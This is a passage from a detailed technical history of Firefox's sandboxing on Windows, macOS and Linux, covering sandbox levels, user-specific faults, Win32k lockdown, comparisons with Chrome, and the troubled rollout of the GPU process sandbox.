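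The fallback happens silently, and the preference still shows 8. A user who changes a media setting to fix a video problem may not know that the change also loosens the sandbox for every website. Staying at level 8 would be worse for most people, though, because the feature they had just changed would fail without an obvious reason.

Mozilla introduced the idea of an effective level in 2017, when it decided to raise any setting below 1 to 1 on Windows and macOS. While reviewing that patch, Owen noticed that Firefox's troubleshooting page, `about:support`, would show the number in the preference while crash reports would contain the adjusted one. He worried that this would confuse anyone debugging a problem. Alex Gaynor, who wrote the patch, put the calculation into one shared function. According to Mozilla, usage statistics then recorded the effective level, while `about:support` showed both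 numbers.

### Faults that only appeared on users' machines

Some of the hardest faults depended on how an employer or a user had set up Windows. Automated tests rarely covered these setups, and Mozilla's testers could not always recreate them.

After updating to Firefox 50, one user could no longer open a home page he had written and saved in his Downloads folder. Notepad could open the file, and Firefox 49 had displayed it. Running Firefox 50 as an administrator didn't help. A tester at Mozilla tried two versions of Windows and couldn't reproduce the problem.

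Owen asked the user to set the sandbox level to 0, and the file opened. He also asked for the permissions on the file and its parent folders, which showed that the user's account belonged to a domain in Active Directory, the system many organisations use to manage their Windows accounts. Owen suspected a connection but could not reproduce the fault either, so he sent the user two experimental builds, and both worked.

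The fix changed how the USER_NON_ADMIN token treated the user's groups. The token had kept a short list of approved groups and marked all others as "deny only", so users whose access depended on any other group, such as one created by an employer, lost that access. The new version marks only known administrator groups. A colleague objected that such a list goes out of date whenever Microsoft adds an administrator group. Owen shared the concern but pointed out that the alternative was no restriction at all. He never identified which group had caused the bug, according to Mozilla's *[e10s] Local HTML cannot be opened in Firefox 50*.

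The same change also fixed printing for some people. Mozilla did not issue an extra update for Firefox 50 or 51, so Release users waited for version 52. Mozilla's testers removed the bug from their list of fixes to verify because they had no steps to reproduce it.

A different fault stopped all web pages from loading, although Firefox's window still opened. Firefox 56 began placing content processes in a Windows job object. On Windows 7, this failed if Firefox itself was already running in a job, which happened in remote desktop sessions and when people started Firefox with `runas`, a command for running a program under another account. Some people used `runas` because they thought it made browsing safer.

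Owen suspected the cause from Mozilla's statistics on failed process launches. No automated test started Firefox this way, and he thought such tests would be "quite complicated to set up". His patch leaves out the job only when Windows would refuse it. According to Mozilla's *Firefox fails to launch on Windows 7 when already running*, leaving it out makes the sandbox slightly worse at preventing a content process from starting programs, shutting down Windows or using the clipboard. The token and integrity label stay in place.

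The patch also made Firefox report when it used this exception, with separate entries for remote and local sessions. Owen wanted to know whether he could later remove the exception for people who used `runas`. The fix reached Beta in time for Firefox 56, so the fault in content processes did not affect Release users.

Firefox could not start with a restricted token from some network drives. Owen had already dealt with a related fault and wanted this one solved before he made the policy stricter. Since Firefox 55, the browser has checked at start-up whether its program file is on a network drive. If so, it creates tokens without the second access check, as Mozilla's *Running Firefox from some network drives fails* explains. This is a larger concession than leaving out the job, because the second check stops a content process from using the user's own rights. By late 2024, the code for the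 USER_RESTRICTED token partly compensated by marking the user's identity as "deny only" in the first check. The same code still carries a warning, reproduced in Owen's December patch, that dropping the second check "weakens the sandbox".

### Exceptions instead of a lower level

In each of these cases, the fault had a known and limited cause, so Owen weakened one part of the sandbox on the affected machines instead of lowering the level for everyone. All other users kept the full restriction, and affected users kept most of it. Pascutto did lower the level for everyone with Linux level 3, which made sense because many features failed at once.

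On Linux, users can write such exceptions themselves, as comma-separated lists in three preferences:

| Preference | What the user lists |
|---|---|
| `security.sandbox.content.read_path_whitelist` | Paths that content processes may read |
| `security.sandbox.content.write_path_whitelist` | Paths that content processes may write to |
| `security.sandbox.content.syscall_whitelist` | Numbers of system calls that the filter should allow |

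A slash at the end of a path extends the exception to everything inside that folder. To find out which paths to list, a user can start Firefox from a terminal with the environment variable `MOZ_SANDBOX_LOGGING=1`, which makes it print the requests that the sandbox blocks, according to Mozilla's documentation.

Suppose a distribution keeps its fonts in an unusual folder and text fails to appear. Setting the level to 2 would bring the text back, because content processes could then read the whole disk. They would also regain network connections, access to the X display server and the blocked device commands, all unrelated to fonts. Adding an entry for the font folder fixes the text without restoring any of this access.

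Broad entries in these lists can still do harm. A user who allows writing to the whole home folder, for example, again allows the login-script attack that level 2 was meant to stop. The preferences also save people on unusual systems from having to compile their own version of Firefox, which could easily have a weaker sandbox than a standard build with a few extra allowed paths.

### How Mozilla closed most of the opt-out

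Developers at first turned Firefox's sandboxes on and off with environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. In 2014 Owen suggested adding a preference so that more people could opt in to the Windows content sandbox and test it. He wanted the preference only on Nightly, according to Mozilla's *Allow the Windows content sandbox to be enabled*.

In Firefox 49, Owen made level 0 disable the sandbox completely for the Beta experiments, which Mozilla ran through add-ons that changed preferences. His reviewer, Tim Abraldes, was nervous about allowing this in the release version. He suggested that 0 should mean "use default" there, and that invalid values should give the strictest sandbox rather than the weakest. Owen replied that level 0 was a temporary tool. According to Mozilla, he planned to enforce a minimum level before the sandbox shipped in the release version,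 as Mozilla had done for plugins, and to leave only an environment variable for people who needed a lower level.

Firefox 55 introduced the minimum, raising any lower setting to level 1 on Windows and macOS. Jim Mathies proposed it to protect people who might turn the sandbox off by accident or be tricked into doing so. The developers decided that Nightly users could still choose level 0. An early version of the patch also removed the description of level 0 for Linux, but Owen objected that Linux should stay as it was. Nobody in the Mozilla review explained why Linux should be treated differently.

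Gaynor went further in Mozilla's *Stop using the sandbox levels prefs on macOS* and proposed removing the choice of level on macOS. He knew of no remaining reason for anyone to lower it. He wrote that the levels affected only file access there, and that developers looking for a fault usually disabled the whole sandbox with the environment variable. Each new restriction could have its own preference until it became the default. Mozilla gave the proposal a low priority and did not assign it to anyone.

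The platforms have diverged since Firefox 55 introduced the minimum. The current code at Mozilla allows the following:

| Platform | Lowest effective level through the preference | What content processes regain there |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 6, on every channel | Reading files open to all users; a low instead of an untrusted integrity label |
| macOS | 1, or 0 on Nightly | Reading files anywhere on the disk; at 0, all of the user's access |
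| Linux | 0; Firefox raises 1 to 2 | At 0, all of the user's access |

Mozilla has gone furthest on Windows, where even Nightly users can no longer turn the content sandbox off through the preference. The minimum level there has risen from 1 to 6 as the default has risen to 8. On macOS the minimum is still 1. Mozilla still enforces minimum levels, so it has evidently not adopted Gaynor's proposal to remove the levels.

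The environment variable `MOZ_DISABLE_CONTENT_SANDBOX` still works on all three platforms. Firefox checks it before applying any minimum level, and if it is set, the effective level becomes 0. Mozilla describes the variable as a debugging aid and instructs Windows users to set it in a command window and start Firefox from there. The setting then disappears when the window closes, whereas a changed preference stays in the user's profile until someone changes it back.

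## Moving work out of a process before removing its access

An attacker who takes over the process can use any access an exception allows. Instead of adding an exception, developers can forward the denied call to a more privileged process or rewrite the program so the confined process no longer needs to make the call.

Firefox's developers used these two alternatives for Win32k lockdown, which blocks the Windows kernel's window and graphics calls. They could not allow individual calls. Microsoft had built a filter that blocks only some of them, but according to James Forshaw, a security researcher at Google's Project Zero, only Microsoft's own programs could use it at the time. Mozilla therefore had to deal with every one the content process depended on. Alex Gaynor opened Mozilla's *[meta] Remove win32k access from content process* in 2017 to track the work, and Mozilla announced the result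 with Firefox 100 in May 2022.

The calls lead to win32k.sys, the kernel driver behind Windows' graphical interface. In the first versions of Windows NT, most of this code ran outside the kernel. Microsoft moved much of it inside for NT 4 to make it faster, years before the company put security first. Forshaw counts over a thousand system calls in the driver and mentions a single research project that found 31 flaws in it. An attacker who exploits such a flaw can break out of the sandbox. Since Windows 8, a process has been able to give up access to all of these calls at once.

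### Sending drawing to the GPU process

Drawing was the largest dependency. Firefox's content processes used to draw pages through several Windows interfaces, falling back to the next when a better one was unavailable. Moving each interface to another process would have taken a lot of work. Firefox instead switched to WebRender, a rendering engine that draws in the GPU process, and completed the change in Firefox 92, according to Mozilla. If a machine's graphics driver is too faulty to use, WebRender draws in software.

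Web pages can also draw through Canvas 2D, a scripting interface for two-dimensional graphics. Firefox now records a page's Canvas commands in the content process and plays them back in the GPU process. This feature first shipped in Firefox 84, where a Mozilla developer saw the whole window flicker on an Intel graphics chip but not on an Nvidia card. Some web games slowed down in Firefox 86, and a player found that turning the feature off solved the problem. Mozilla's *Web games are slow since v86, solved by disabling gfx.canvas.remote* lists a fix in Firefox 88.

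Reading pixels back was harder to speed up. A script that calls `getImageData()` has to wait while Firefox fetches the finished pixels from the graphics card and sends them over from another process, so pages that call it repeatedly became slower. Mozilla's *(Canvas 2d) getImageData() regressions from remote Canvas* began with a complaint about the frame rate of a browser game in Firefox 97. Firefox now recognises pages that make the call at the start of a frame and prepares the copy in advance. Mozilla gave no figure for the slowdown, and it was still working on other affected pages when it announced the lockdown.

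WebGL also needed new security checks. Firefox used to validate a page's WebGL commands inside the content process. An attacker who controls that process can skip any check that runs there, so Mozilla had to build an interface that validates the commands in the GPU process. Without it, the attacker could still send harmful commands through the GPU process to the graphics driver.

### Form controls and line breaks

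Buttons, checkboxes and other form controls originally came from the operating system. Forwarding did not suit them because they come in many sizes and styles and must respond to user input. Firefox now draws them itself, in one style for all platforms. Some people prefer the native look, but most websites style their own controls. Scrollbars are visible on most pages, so Firefox draws those to match the system's theme.

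Firefox crashed while looking for line breaks when its developers ran the full test suite with win32k calls blocked. They thought they had already found everything that needed those calls. Firefox can find line breaks itself in most languages, but its support for Thai, Lao, Tibetan and Khmer was imperfect, so it used Windows' line-breaking functions, which needed win32k.

Mozilla's *Uniscribe ScriptBreak crashes with win32k lockdown enabled* describes a stopgap for Firefox 88 in which the browser, under lockdown, used its own simpler line-breaking rules and put some breaks in the wrong place. Owen accepted this because lockdown was off by default and only testers would notice. The stopgap existed only in Nightly, so Beta and Release users who had found the hidden preference and turned lockdown on still had crashes, for example on Google's sign-in page. The developers first suspected Fission,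 Firefox's project to give each website its own process, because the early crash reports all came from people who had also turned it on. The lockdown state in the crash reports pointed to the real cause.

A new text library would eventually have let Firefox handle all scripts without Windows, but Mozilla did not want to delay the lockdown for it. According to Mozilla's *[Win32k lockdown] NS_GetComplexLineBreaks crash*, Firefox 95 instead forwards the text to the parent process through the sandbox's own message system. In *Add Uniscribe Line Breaking via chromium-sandbox IPC*, Owen (2021) made Firefox split text that was too long for one message into chunks. Forwarding was slow at first, but caching earlier results made performance satisfactory and sometimes better than before, because Firefox often no longer had to call Windows. Owen also added a test that compares the forwarded line breaks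 with those Windows returns directly.

### Libraries that load the blocked code

Firefox can avoid loading user32.dll, one of the Windows libraries that make win32k calls, but it cannot stop other companies' software from injecting libraries that load user32.dll. This can break COM, the Windows mechanism that lets programs use each other's components. If user32.dll is loaded when COM starts, COM calls it to get the process's desktop and window station. Under lockdown this call fails, and COM stops working without any visible error. Firefox's support for screen readers and other accessibility tools depends on COM, so that support stops working too.

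Mozilla had already met a version of this problem in Firefox's media-decoding process, which has far fewer dependencies than a content process and got Win32k lockdown in Firefox 67. When developers tried to move another audio decoder into it, Windows returned an out-of-memory error. Mozilla's *win32k lockdown causes mscom::ProcessRuntime::InitializeSecurity to fail* traces the error to a missing step in starting COM. The developers had removed that step for the lockdown, and when they put it back, the lockdown made it fail.

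On Windows 10 version 1709 and later, Firefox can block COM's request and force it to use another method, so Mozilla's *Limit win32k lockdown for content to win10 1709 (build 16299) or later* kept the lockdown off on older versions. Mozilla tried to lift the limit, but injected libraries still loaded user32 too early and caused many crashes. Owen planned to start COM sooner. The groundwork was ready about three years later, but by then the affected Windows versions were so old that the developers no longer thought them worth the effort, according to Mozilla's *Revert the CreatorsUpdate Restriction on Win32k Lockdown*.

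Keeping the libraries out also made Firefox faster. Mozilla measured a gain of about 15 percent when opening new tabs. In its automated tests on Nightly, the time to start a content process fell from about 70 to 59 milliseconds in two of three configurations.

### The same work on macOS and Linux

Once WebGL and form controls no longer depended on the operating system's graphics services, Mozilla could remove similar access on its other platforms. On macOS, it aimed to remove access to the WindowServer. It had already removed one WindowServer permission in Firefox 57. Early tests had suggested that removing it would slow some operations by 10 to 20 percent, but the difference was indistinguishable from noise when the developer repeated the tests, according to Mozilla's *Remove com.apple.windowserver.active from the content process Mac sandbox*.

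Firefox also contained code to disconnect content processes from the WindowServer completely. Alex Plaskett, who filed Mozilla's *WindowServer connection never being terminated*, discovered that this code never ran because a default preference caused Firefox to skip it. Firefox's developers then found that they, like the developers of every other browser, had been using Apple's undocumented disconnection functions incorrectly. Using them correctly closed the connection but also broke OpenGL, the graphics interface that WebGL relied on, so WebGL had worked for years only because the connection stayed open.

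Mozilla removed content processes' access to the WindowServer in Firefox 95, after moving WebGL to another process. This cut the time to start a content process by about 30 to 70 percent. The largest reduction was on Mozilla's test machines, where the time fell from 420 to 109 milliseconds in one configuration. On a 2020 MacBook Pro with Apple's M1 chip, it fell by only 22 milliseconds, from 70 to 48, mostly because Firefox no longer spent about 20 milliseconds contacting the WindowServer to set the process's name.

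On Linux, Mozilla wanted to cut the content process's connection to the X server. Jed Davis opened the Mozilla bug *Firefox content process has a live connection to the X11 server* because any program with such a connection can read other programs' windows, record what the user types and send false input. He thought a process shouldn't be called sandboxed if an attacker could turn it into "a clandestine remote access tool and keylogger".

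The X server has a mode for untrusted programs, which could have served as a compromise. When a developer tried it, graphics acceleration and copy and paste stopped working. Flash was another obstacle because its plugin code expected the content process to be connected to the X server. Mozilla didn't solve this problem and waited until it could drop Flash.

The connection also caused crashes. Each content process opened two connections, and the X server allowed 256, so with Fission, people with many tabs open could reach the limit. Mozilla first stopped Firefox from keeping unneeded connections open. This helped with the crashes but not with security, because an attacker could still open a new connection. Firefox 99 then blocked content processes from connecting to the X server at all, a change announced in Mozilla's *99.0 Firefox Release* on 5 April 2022.

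Moving WebGL back into the content process could disable the lockdown on Windows, and it kept the WindowServer connection on macOS. On Linux, Firefox kept the restriction, so WebGL broke unless the user also lifted the restriction.

### From a Nightly experiment to Firefox 100.0.1

Mozilla turned on Win32k lockdown for a growing share of users over more than a year:

| When | Who had Win32k lockdown in content processes |
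|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nightly users who chose it under "Nightly Experiments" |
| Early 2022, Firefox 99 | Nightly users by default |
| 15 March to 12 April 2022 | Half of the Beta users in an experiment |
| 19 April to 17 May 2022 | Half of a 10 percent sample of Release users |
| From 5 May 2022, Firefox 100.0 | Release users in a remote staged rollout |
| 16 May 2022, Firefox 100.0.1 | Release users by default |

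From 2022, Windows versions before 1709 were excluded.

Mozilla developers backed out win32k lockdown as the Nightly default three times. They withdrew the first patch because an automated test failed. The second reached users and broke web pages on at least Windows 8.1. Mozilla's *Enable win32k lockdown by default in Nightly* records a third backout after further test failures. The developers then adapted a test to the new default and re-enabled it, and this time it stayed in place.

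A process has to have the lockdown from its start, but Mozilla's remote-control system for experiments changes preferences during Firefox's startup, after the first content process has launched. *Add win32k Experiment Enrollment Prefs* solved this by saving the user's assigned group in a second preference, which Firefox read at the next startup. Safe mode, a missing requirement or the user's own choice overrode the assigned group. Firefox also recorded why lockdown was on or off, so analysts could separate people assigned to the control group from people whose machines did not support lockdown.

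Both experiments compared crash rates between users with and without lockdown, as Mozilla's *[Experiment] Pref-Flip Experiment* specifies for Beta. Mozilla did not publish the results with its plans, but it went ahead with the release. A developer later noticed a possible slight increase in one kind of crash, though he found it hard to tell.

Mozilla announced Win32k lockdown as part of Firefox 100 but listed it in the release notes for 100.0.1, because the rollout spanned both versions. The first six Beta builds of version 100 had lockdown on by default, but Mozilla then limited that default to early Beta builds so it could control the rollout remotely. Version 100.0 therefore shipped with lockdown off, and Mozilla began turning it on for some users on 5 May. Owen restored the default in Mozilla's *Re-enable Win32k Lockdown by Default*, and Mozilla shipped it in 100.0.1 on 16 May (*100.0.1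 Firefox Release*, 2022).

On some office computers, Firefox then opened but couldn't load websites or the built-in pages that would have helped diagnose the problem. An administrator narrowed the cause to three settings in Exploit Protection, a Windows feature that adds security checks to chosen programs. These settings matched those for Firefox in a security baseline that Microsoft had recommended for Windows 10 version 1709.

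Mozilla's developers had found this conflict in 2018. As one of them recalled, they reported it to Microsoft, which corrected the baseline, "and then we forgot about it after 4 years". Organisations that had applied the old baseline still had its settings. According to Mozilla's *Outdated Exploit Protection Security Baseline causes browser to fail to load any*, Firefox 102 fixed the problem by looking for these settings in the Windows registry and turning the lockdown off if it finds them.

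### Chrome's earlier lockdown

Chrome's content processes had Win32k lockdown seven years before Firefox's. A Chromium developer, ananta, first added it as a command-line option, off by default, in *Allow the MITIGATION_WIN32K_DISABLE process mitigation to be set in the renderer sandbox*. In May 2015, *Remove Win32k fieldtrial, flag and switches, and make default enabled* (Harris, 2015) turned it on permanently for Windows versions that supported it. Forshaw estimates that the whole effort took around two years.

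Chromium had less to move than Firefox. On Linux, for example, its GPU process already held the graphics drivers and the X server connection, while Firefox's content processes still used both directly. Chromium's developers still had to replace the old Windows font code and intercept several functions that the Windows libraries call when they load. They also had to repair the lockdown after an unrelated change to display scaling. The new code called Windows to get the screen's scale factor, which crashed or failed under lockdown. According to Chromium's *Get Win32K lockdown for renderers working again on Windows 8+*, the content process now gets the scale factor from its command line.

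In 2016, Chrome 54 extended the lockdown on Windows 10 to the separate processes that ran Flash, the PDF viewer and Widevine. Forshaw began work on this second stage after an attack that combined a Flash flaw with a win32k flaw was leaked. Soon after its release, the extended lockdown blocked a real exploit chain.

He looked for win32k calls by listing the Windows functions that each plugin declared it would use, and by running the plugins under a debugger that stopped at every win32k call. Almost all the calls concerned fonts. For the PDF viewer, he could reuse code from Linux and macOS. Google did not have Flash's source code, so he needed Adobe's help to change the plugin.

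Both methods missed the calls for copy-protected video. Some videos play only if the connection to the display is encrypted, but plugins loaded the functions for this only when needed, and Forshaw had not tested such a video. Neither Adobe's copy-protection team nor Widevine's could easily change its code, so he forwarded these calls to a Chrome process without the lockdown. The plugin and the graphics driver already encrypt their messages to each other, so the extra process does not weaken the copy protection. He was less comfortable with sending a graphics driver data that he could not read.

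Testing took longer than writing the code. Google turned the lockdown on for random groups of users on its pre-release channels and compared crashes, hangs and start-up times. Chrome became less stable on Windows 8.1 and earlier, probably because antivirus products and other injected software made Win32k calls. Forshaw could not find the exact cause, so Google limited this second stage to Windows 10, where stability, if anything, improved. He hoped to return to the older versions later. In Chrome 54, Google could still switch the lockdown off remotely. From Chrome 56, a user could disable it only with a command-line option that also removed Win32k lockdown from content processes.

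### Choosing a response to a denied call

When a process doesn't use the result of a call, the best fix is to remove the need for the call. Firefox's content processes were requesting display details from Windows that appear only on `about:support`, so Mozilla restricted the call to the parent process. In March 2021, a similar call prevented Nightly testers whose computers had two graphics chips from loading any page under lockdown, because each content process crashed while collecting information about the graphics hardware. Chris Martin, the engineer who investigated, found that the process either didn't use this information or needed only a small part of it, which it could get without win32k. Mozilla's *Permanent content crashes in [@ DdQueryDisplaySettingsUniqueness], [@ GdiEntry13] with win32k lockdown enabled* describes how he removed the collection and added checks to catch any later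 code that tried to use it.

Forwarding makes sense if the process needs the result and can request it in a form that the receiver can check. For example, a request for line breaks contains only text and returns only positions. But forwarding adds delay, and an attacker can send requests to the receiving code. This makes it a poor choice for calls that a process makes constantly, unless caching results or recording many commands and sending them together reduces the number of messages.

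An exception is reasonable while developers build one of the other solutions. Mozilla left lockdown off for the process that displays local files because it loaded file icons through Windows, then turned it on once another process could supply the icons, according to Mozilla's *Re-enable win32k lockdown for file content processes when pref set*. Mozilla also turned lockdown off in the audio-decoding process to unblock other work and restored it in Firefox 117. Each exception exposed one type of process for a limited time and left ordinary web pages under the full restriction.

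Sometimes none of the three is ready in time. Hardware video encoding during calls crashed under lockdown, and a Mozilla developer suggested using software encoding until a utility process could take over. Windows Error Reporting, which records crashes that Firefox's own crash reporter may miss, still fails for locked-down processes because Firefox's module for it makes win32k calls. Mozilla's *Windows Error Reporting does not work for child processes when Win32k lockdown* proposes that the module pass the basic facts of a crash to the parent process, which would write the full record.

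## Confining the GPU process in Firefox and Chromium

Mozilla cut off Firefox's content processes from the graphics driver by moving their drawing work to the GPU process. That process now draws every page and passes WebGL commands to the driver, which makes it a natural next target for an attacker who has taken over a content process. On Windows, Release users had no GPU sandbox until Firefox 110, so the GPU process ran with all of the user's rights for the ten versions after Win32k lockdown shipped.

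Jim Mathies had asked for a sandbox years earlier, when he opened Mozilla's *Enable sandbox protections for the Windows GPU process* in 2017. He expected the GPU process to need most of the system interfaces that content processes used at the time, plus those for painting into a window. He still wanted it locked down early so developers would test their graphics changes inside a sandbox.

The GPU process is hard to confine because of what it needs to access. It loads the graphics card maker's driver libraries, whose behavior browser developers can't change or fully predict. It puts finished frames into windows that belong to the parent process, which runs at a higher integrity level. It has to read font files to draw text. It also keeps a cache of shaders, which are small programs that run on the graphics card. Compiling shaders takes time, so Firefox saves the compiled versions in a folder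 in the user's profile.

Each of these needs broke at least one of Mozilla's attempts on Windows:

| Firefox version | Who had the GPU sandbox | What broke |
|---|---|---|
| 55 (2017) | Nightly, then withdrawn | Virtual reality |
| 67 (2019) | Nightly, then withdrawn | Transparent menus; speed of session restore |
| 77 and 78 (2020) | Nightly, without Intel graphics in 78; withdrawn both times | Scrolling with the mouse wheel |
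| 108 (2022) | Nightly | Scrolling, the shader cache and hardware rendering, each for some users |
| 109 | Early Beta | Scrolling |
| 110 (2023) | Release | Scrolling, for users of one mouse program |
| 144 (2025) | Nightly, with the stricter USER_LIMITED token | Start-up speed and fonts, in earlier tries |
| 146 (2025) | Early Beta, with USER_LIMITED | A few font crashes, already seen on Nightly |

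### The first attempt and virtual reality

The first patch gave the GPU process the USER_LOCKDOWN token and an untrusted integrity label, close to the strictest sandbox that Windows offers. In the developer's tests, only the job object and the separate desktop caused failures, because the GPU process could no longer look up a window that the parent process had passed to it. Bob Owen doubted that the other restrictions could work and asked for tests with and without hardware acceleration.

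His doubt was justified, because the strict sandbox had stopped the GPU process from using the graphics card and Firefox had fallen back to drawing in software. Pages looked fine, even those with WebGL, but `about:support` showed the fallback. The developer loosened his stricter setting, level 2, to the USER_LIMITED token and low integrity. Mozilla then turned on the weaker level 1 in Firefox 55 and planned to raise Nightly to level 2 soon afterwards.

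Mozilla applied the sandbox to the GPU process as early as possible, rather than waiting until Firefox had set up its Direct3D device. (Direct3D is Windows' interface for 3D graphics, and a device is a program's connection to the graphics card.) David Anderson, a graphics engineer, had seen a risk in setting up the device first. If the final token did not permit a new device, Firefox might have to kill the GPU process every time it needed one. Because the sandbox started early, the rights it left had to be enough for the driver.

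Level 1 broke WebVR, an interface that let web pages use virtual-reality headsets. The GPU process loaded the SteamVR and Oculus libraries, and the sandbox stopped the SteamVR library from sending messages to its companion processes. The engineer Kearwood Gilbert warned that the headset makers could change these libraries at any time and that the libraries might do things the sandbox did not allow. Sandbox exceptions written for the libraries' current behaviour could have failed after the next update.

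Mozilla instead moved the headset code into the separate process described earlier, and turned the GPU sandbox off until that process was ready in 2019. After that, if a user disabled the separate process, the headset code ran in the GPU process again and Firefox could not sandbox the GPU process.

Direct3D 11 also stopped working for one Mozilla developer under the new sandbox, apparently because of Visual Studio or Microsoft's graphics debugging tools. Mozilla's usage data showed this was extremely rare, so the developer advised colleagues with the same problem to set the sandbox level to 0.

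### Invisible menus and slow session restore

Chris Martin turned level 1 on again for Nightly in Firefox 67, but a colleague backed it out within days, partly because it slowed Firefox down. On Windows 10 with the WebRender engine, the time to restore a browsing session in Mozilla's automated tests rose from 379 to 885 milliseconds, then fell to 334 after the backout.

Martin later found that the sandbox blocked access to the shader cache, which caused what he called a "HUGE performance backslide". The blocked cache probably explains the slower session restore, because Firefox would have had to recompile its shaders each time it started. In 2020 he added a rule that let the GPU process use the cache folder.

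The other fault took longer to find. Firefox's main menu opened but was invisible. Martin saved the menu's image after Firefox had painted it, and again after compositing, the step that combines painted layers into a finished frame. Both images were correct, so the menu was disappearing after compositing but before it reached the screen.

The menu's window uses transparency, and the GPU process displayed such windows with the Windows function `UpdateLayeredWindow()`. But the window belonged to the parent process, and Windows does not let a low-integrity process change it, so the call failed with an "access denied" error. Firefox's code ignored the error, so the failure did not trigger any of the browser's internal checks.

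Martin tried several ways around the restriction:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Compose transparent windows outside the GPU process | The menu worked, but pop-ups from add-ons broke |
| Give the GPU process a separate window of its own | The whole window became opaque |
| Make the refused call in the parent process | Windows did not let the two processes share the drawing surface |
| Attach a window owned by the GPU process to the parent's window | The menu worked, but add-on pop-ups ignored clicks and some address-bar suggestions disappeared |

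The last change had another drawback. Aaron Klotz, a colleague, pointed out that attaching the windows would also join the two processes' mouse and keyboard input queues, so if one process stopped handling messages, the other would hang. Windows has a function for separating the queues, but when Martin used it, all input to Firefox stopped working.

He then adopted a method he had found in Chromium's code. Chromium's parent process owns the window and a bitmap in memory that it shares with the GPU process. The GPU process draws into the bitmap and notifies the parent when it has finished. The parent then presents the result, so the GPU process never has to touch the window. The parent uses `UpdateLayeredWindow()` for transparent windows and an ordinary copying function for others.

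Firefox needed a slightly different sequence. Martin first wanted the GPU process to request a buffer from the parent and wait for the reply, but Firefox's message system does not let the GPU process send the parent messages of that kind. A workaround would have needed an extra thread to avoid a deadlock. In the version that worked, the parent sets up the buffer, asks the GPU process to compose a frame, and presents the buffer once the frame is done. This returned one small task to the unsandboxed parent, which now receives only finished pixels for these windows.

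### A mouse wheel that stopped scrolling

Mozilla re-enabled the GPU sandbox on Nightly in April 2020, in version 77. Several testers could no longer scroll pages with the mouse wheel, although Ctrl and the wheel still zoomed. Using a tool that searches through old builds, they traced the problem to the sandbox, and setting its level to 0 restored scrolling. Mozilla backed out the change, according to its *Scroll wheel appears to no longer scroll pages (77.0a1 (2020-04-16), windows)*.

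Martin could not reproduce the fault on any of four machines, including two laptops with hardware similar to one tester's. He suspected that tester's antivirus program, Symantec Endpoint Protection, but disabling it made no difference. Turning off hardware acceleration restored scrolling.

The first affected machines seemed to be laptops with Intel graphics, so Mozilla re-enabled the sandbox in Nightly 78 for everyone else. A user with a desktop computer and an AMD card then reported the same fault. The developers left the sandbox on for a while to collect data from affected users. After receiving three sets of data, they turned it off again because they did not expect to fix the problem soon.

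Mozilla was still looking for people who could reproduce the scrolling fault. In *Help request from Firefox developers*, it asked Windows 10 users with a scroll wheel to turn the sandbox on and try scrolling. Martin also built a special version of Firefox that logged all mouse movements, and warned testers not to enter passwords through an on-screen keyboard while it was running. One tester, Giovanni, still had the fault in Nightly with a new profile, but not in the special version. The GPU sandbox remained off by default for two more years.

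### The Nightly default in Firefox 108

On 27 October 2022, Mozilla made level 1 of the GPU sandbox the default in Firefox Nightly 108. This time, `about:support` and crash reports showed the sandbox level, so developers could tell whether a user who reported a fault had the sandbox on.

Three kinds of fault appeared almost immediately. In one, a user's Firefox fell back to software rendering and used the graphics card again only when he set the sandbox level to 0. Mozilla tracked this in a separate bug.

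The shader cache failed on some machines, even though Martin had added the rule for its folder two years earlier. The rule worked on his own computer. A colleague, sotaro, noticed that the cache partly recovered after he ran Firefox once without the sandbox. He suggested the parent process might be involved, because it deletes the cache after a Firefox or driver update.

Martin's temporary fix let the sandboxed GPU process access the entire file system, according to Mozilla's *Shader disk cache is not supported with nightly on Windows*. Another developer objected that such a workaround needed at least a follow-up bug to make sure someone removed it. Martin had already planned to file one and did so.

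The scrolling fault also returned. A tester with the same symptoms asked whether the others used X-Mouse Button Control, a program that changes what a mouse's buttons and wheel do. Two of them did, including the person who had first reported the fault in 2020. Turning off one of the program's options fixed it. After installing the program himself, Martin could finally reproduce the failure, and in Mozilla's *Mousewheel scrolling broken when GPU sandbox is enabled* he explained the cause:

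1. The GPU process owns a small window inside the main Firefox window, because a Windows graphics interface requires the process that draws to own the window. Firefox marks this inner window as disabled, so Windows itself sends it no input.
2. X-Mouse Button Control can scroll whichever window is under the cursor. To do so, it intercepts wheel messages and chooses the receiving window itself. It wrongly chose the GPU process's disabled window.
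3. Without a sandbox, the mistake did no harm, because that window passed the message on to the main window and the page scrolled.
4. With the sandbox, the inner window belonged to a low-integrity process, which may not send messages to a medium-integrity window. The message went no further.

Intel graphics were therefore probably a coincidence. Similar hardware had not helped Martin, presumably because his test machines lacked the mouse program.

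Scrolling also worked if the GPU process started at medium integrity and dropped to low afterwards. Owen had seen this before. Some parts of Windows' user-interface code initialize while a process starts, and a process that starts at medium can still send messages to more privileged windows after the drop. Martin thought this would probably weaken the sandbox a lot, because a compromised GPU process could flood the parent with false input.

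Chromium has a similar window in its GPU process, with the same style settings, but its users could scroll. Martin wrote a tool to watch the messages and saw that X-Mouse Button Control sent Chromium's wheel messages directly to the main window. The program's author told him that he had added workarounds for Chrome and Edge but had never needed one for Firefox. A browser that tightens its sandbox later can therefore run into a problem that other companies have already worked around for its competitors.

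Firefox 109 detects wheel messages that arrive at the wrong window and notes this in `about:support`. The note helps support staff recognise the cause, but users still had to change the option in the mouse program to restore scrolling. Martin had also considered catching misdirected input with an invisible parent-process window on top of the GPU process's window, which might have made Firefox more robust than Chromium, but Mozilla landed only the note for this bug.

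Part of the 2020 failure remains unexplained. Giovanni, one of the first people to see it, had never used X-Mouse Button Control. Martin suspected that other programs redirect wheel messages in the same way, but the only one Giovanni could think of was TeamViewer, a remote-assistance tool. By then Giovanni had a new laptop with a very similar configuration, and the fault no longer occurred.

### From Nightly to Release

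Martin proposed moving the sandbox to Beta once the note was in place. According to Mozilla's *Enable the GPU sandbox in Early Beta*, he wondered whether to restore the limits on file access first, but a colleague saw no reason to wait. Firefox 109's early Beta builds therefore included the GPU sandbox while the workaround for the shader cache was still active.

Beta users soon reported the scrolling fault. Mozilla's *Scrolling using mouse wheel doesn't work at all 109.2* describes a user who had assigned the Home and End keys to his mouse with X-Mouse Button Control and restored scrolling by setting the sandbox level to 0. In Mozilla's *Mousewheel scrolling not working on Windows*, wheel scrolling failed for another user on Nightly and Beta but worked on Release.

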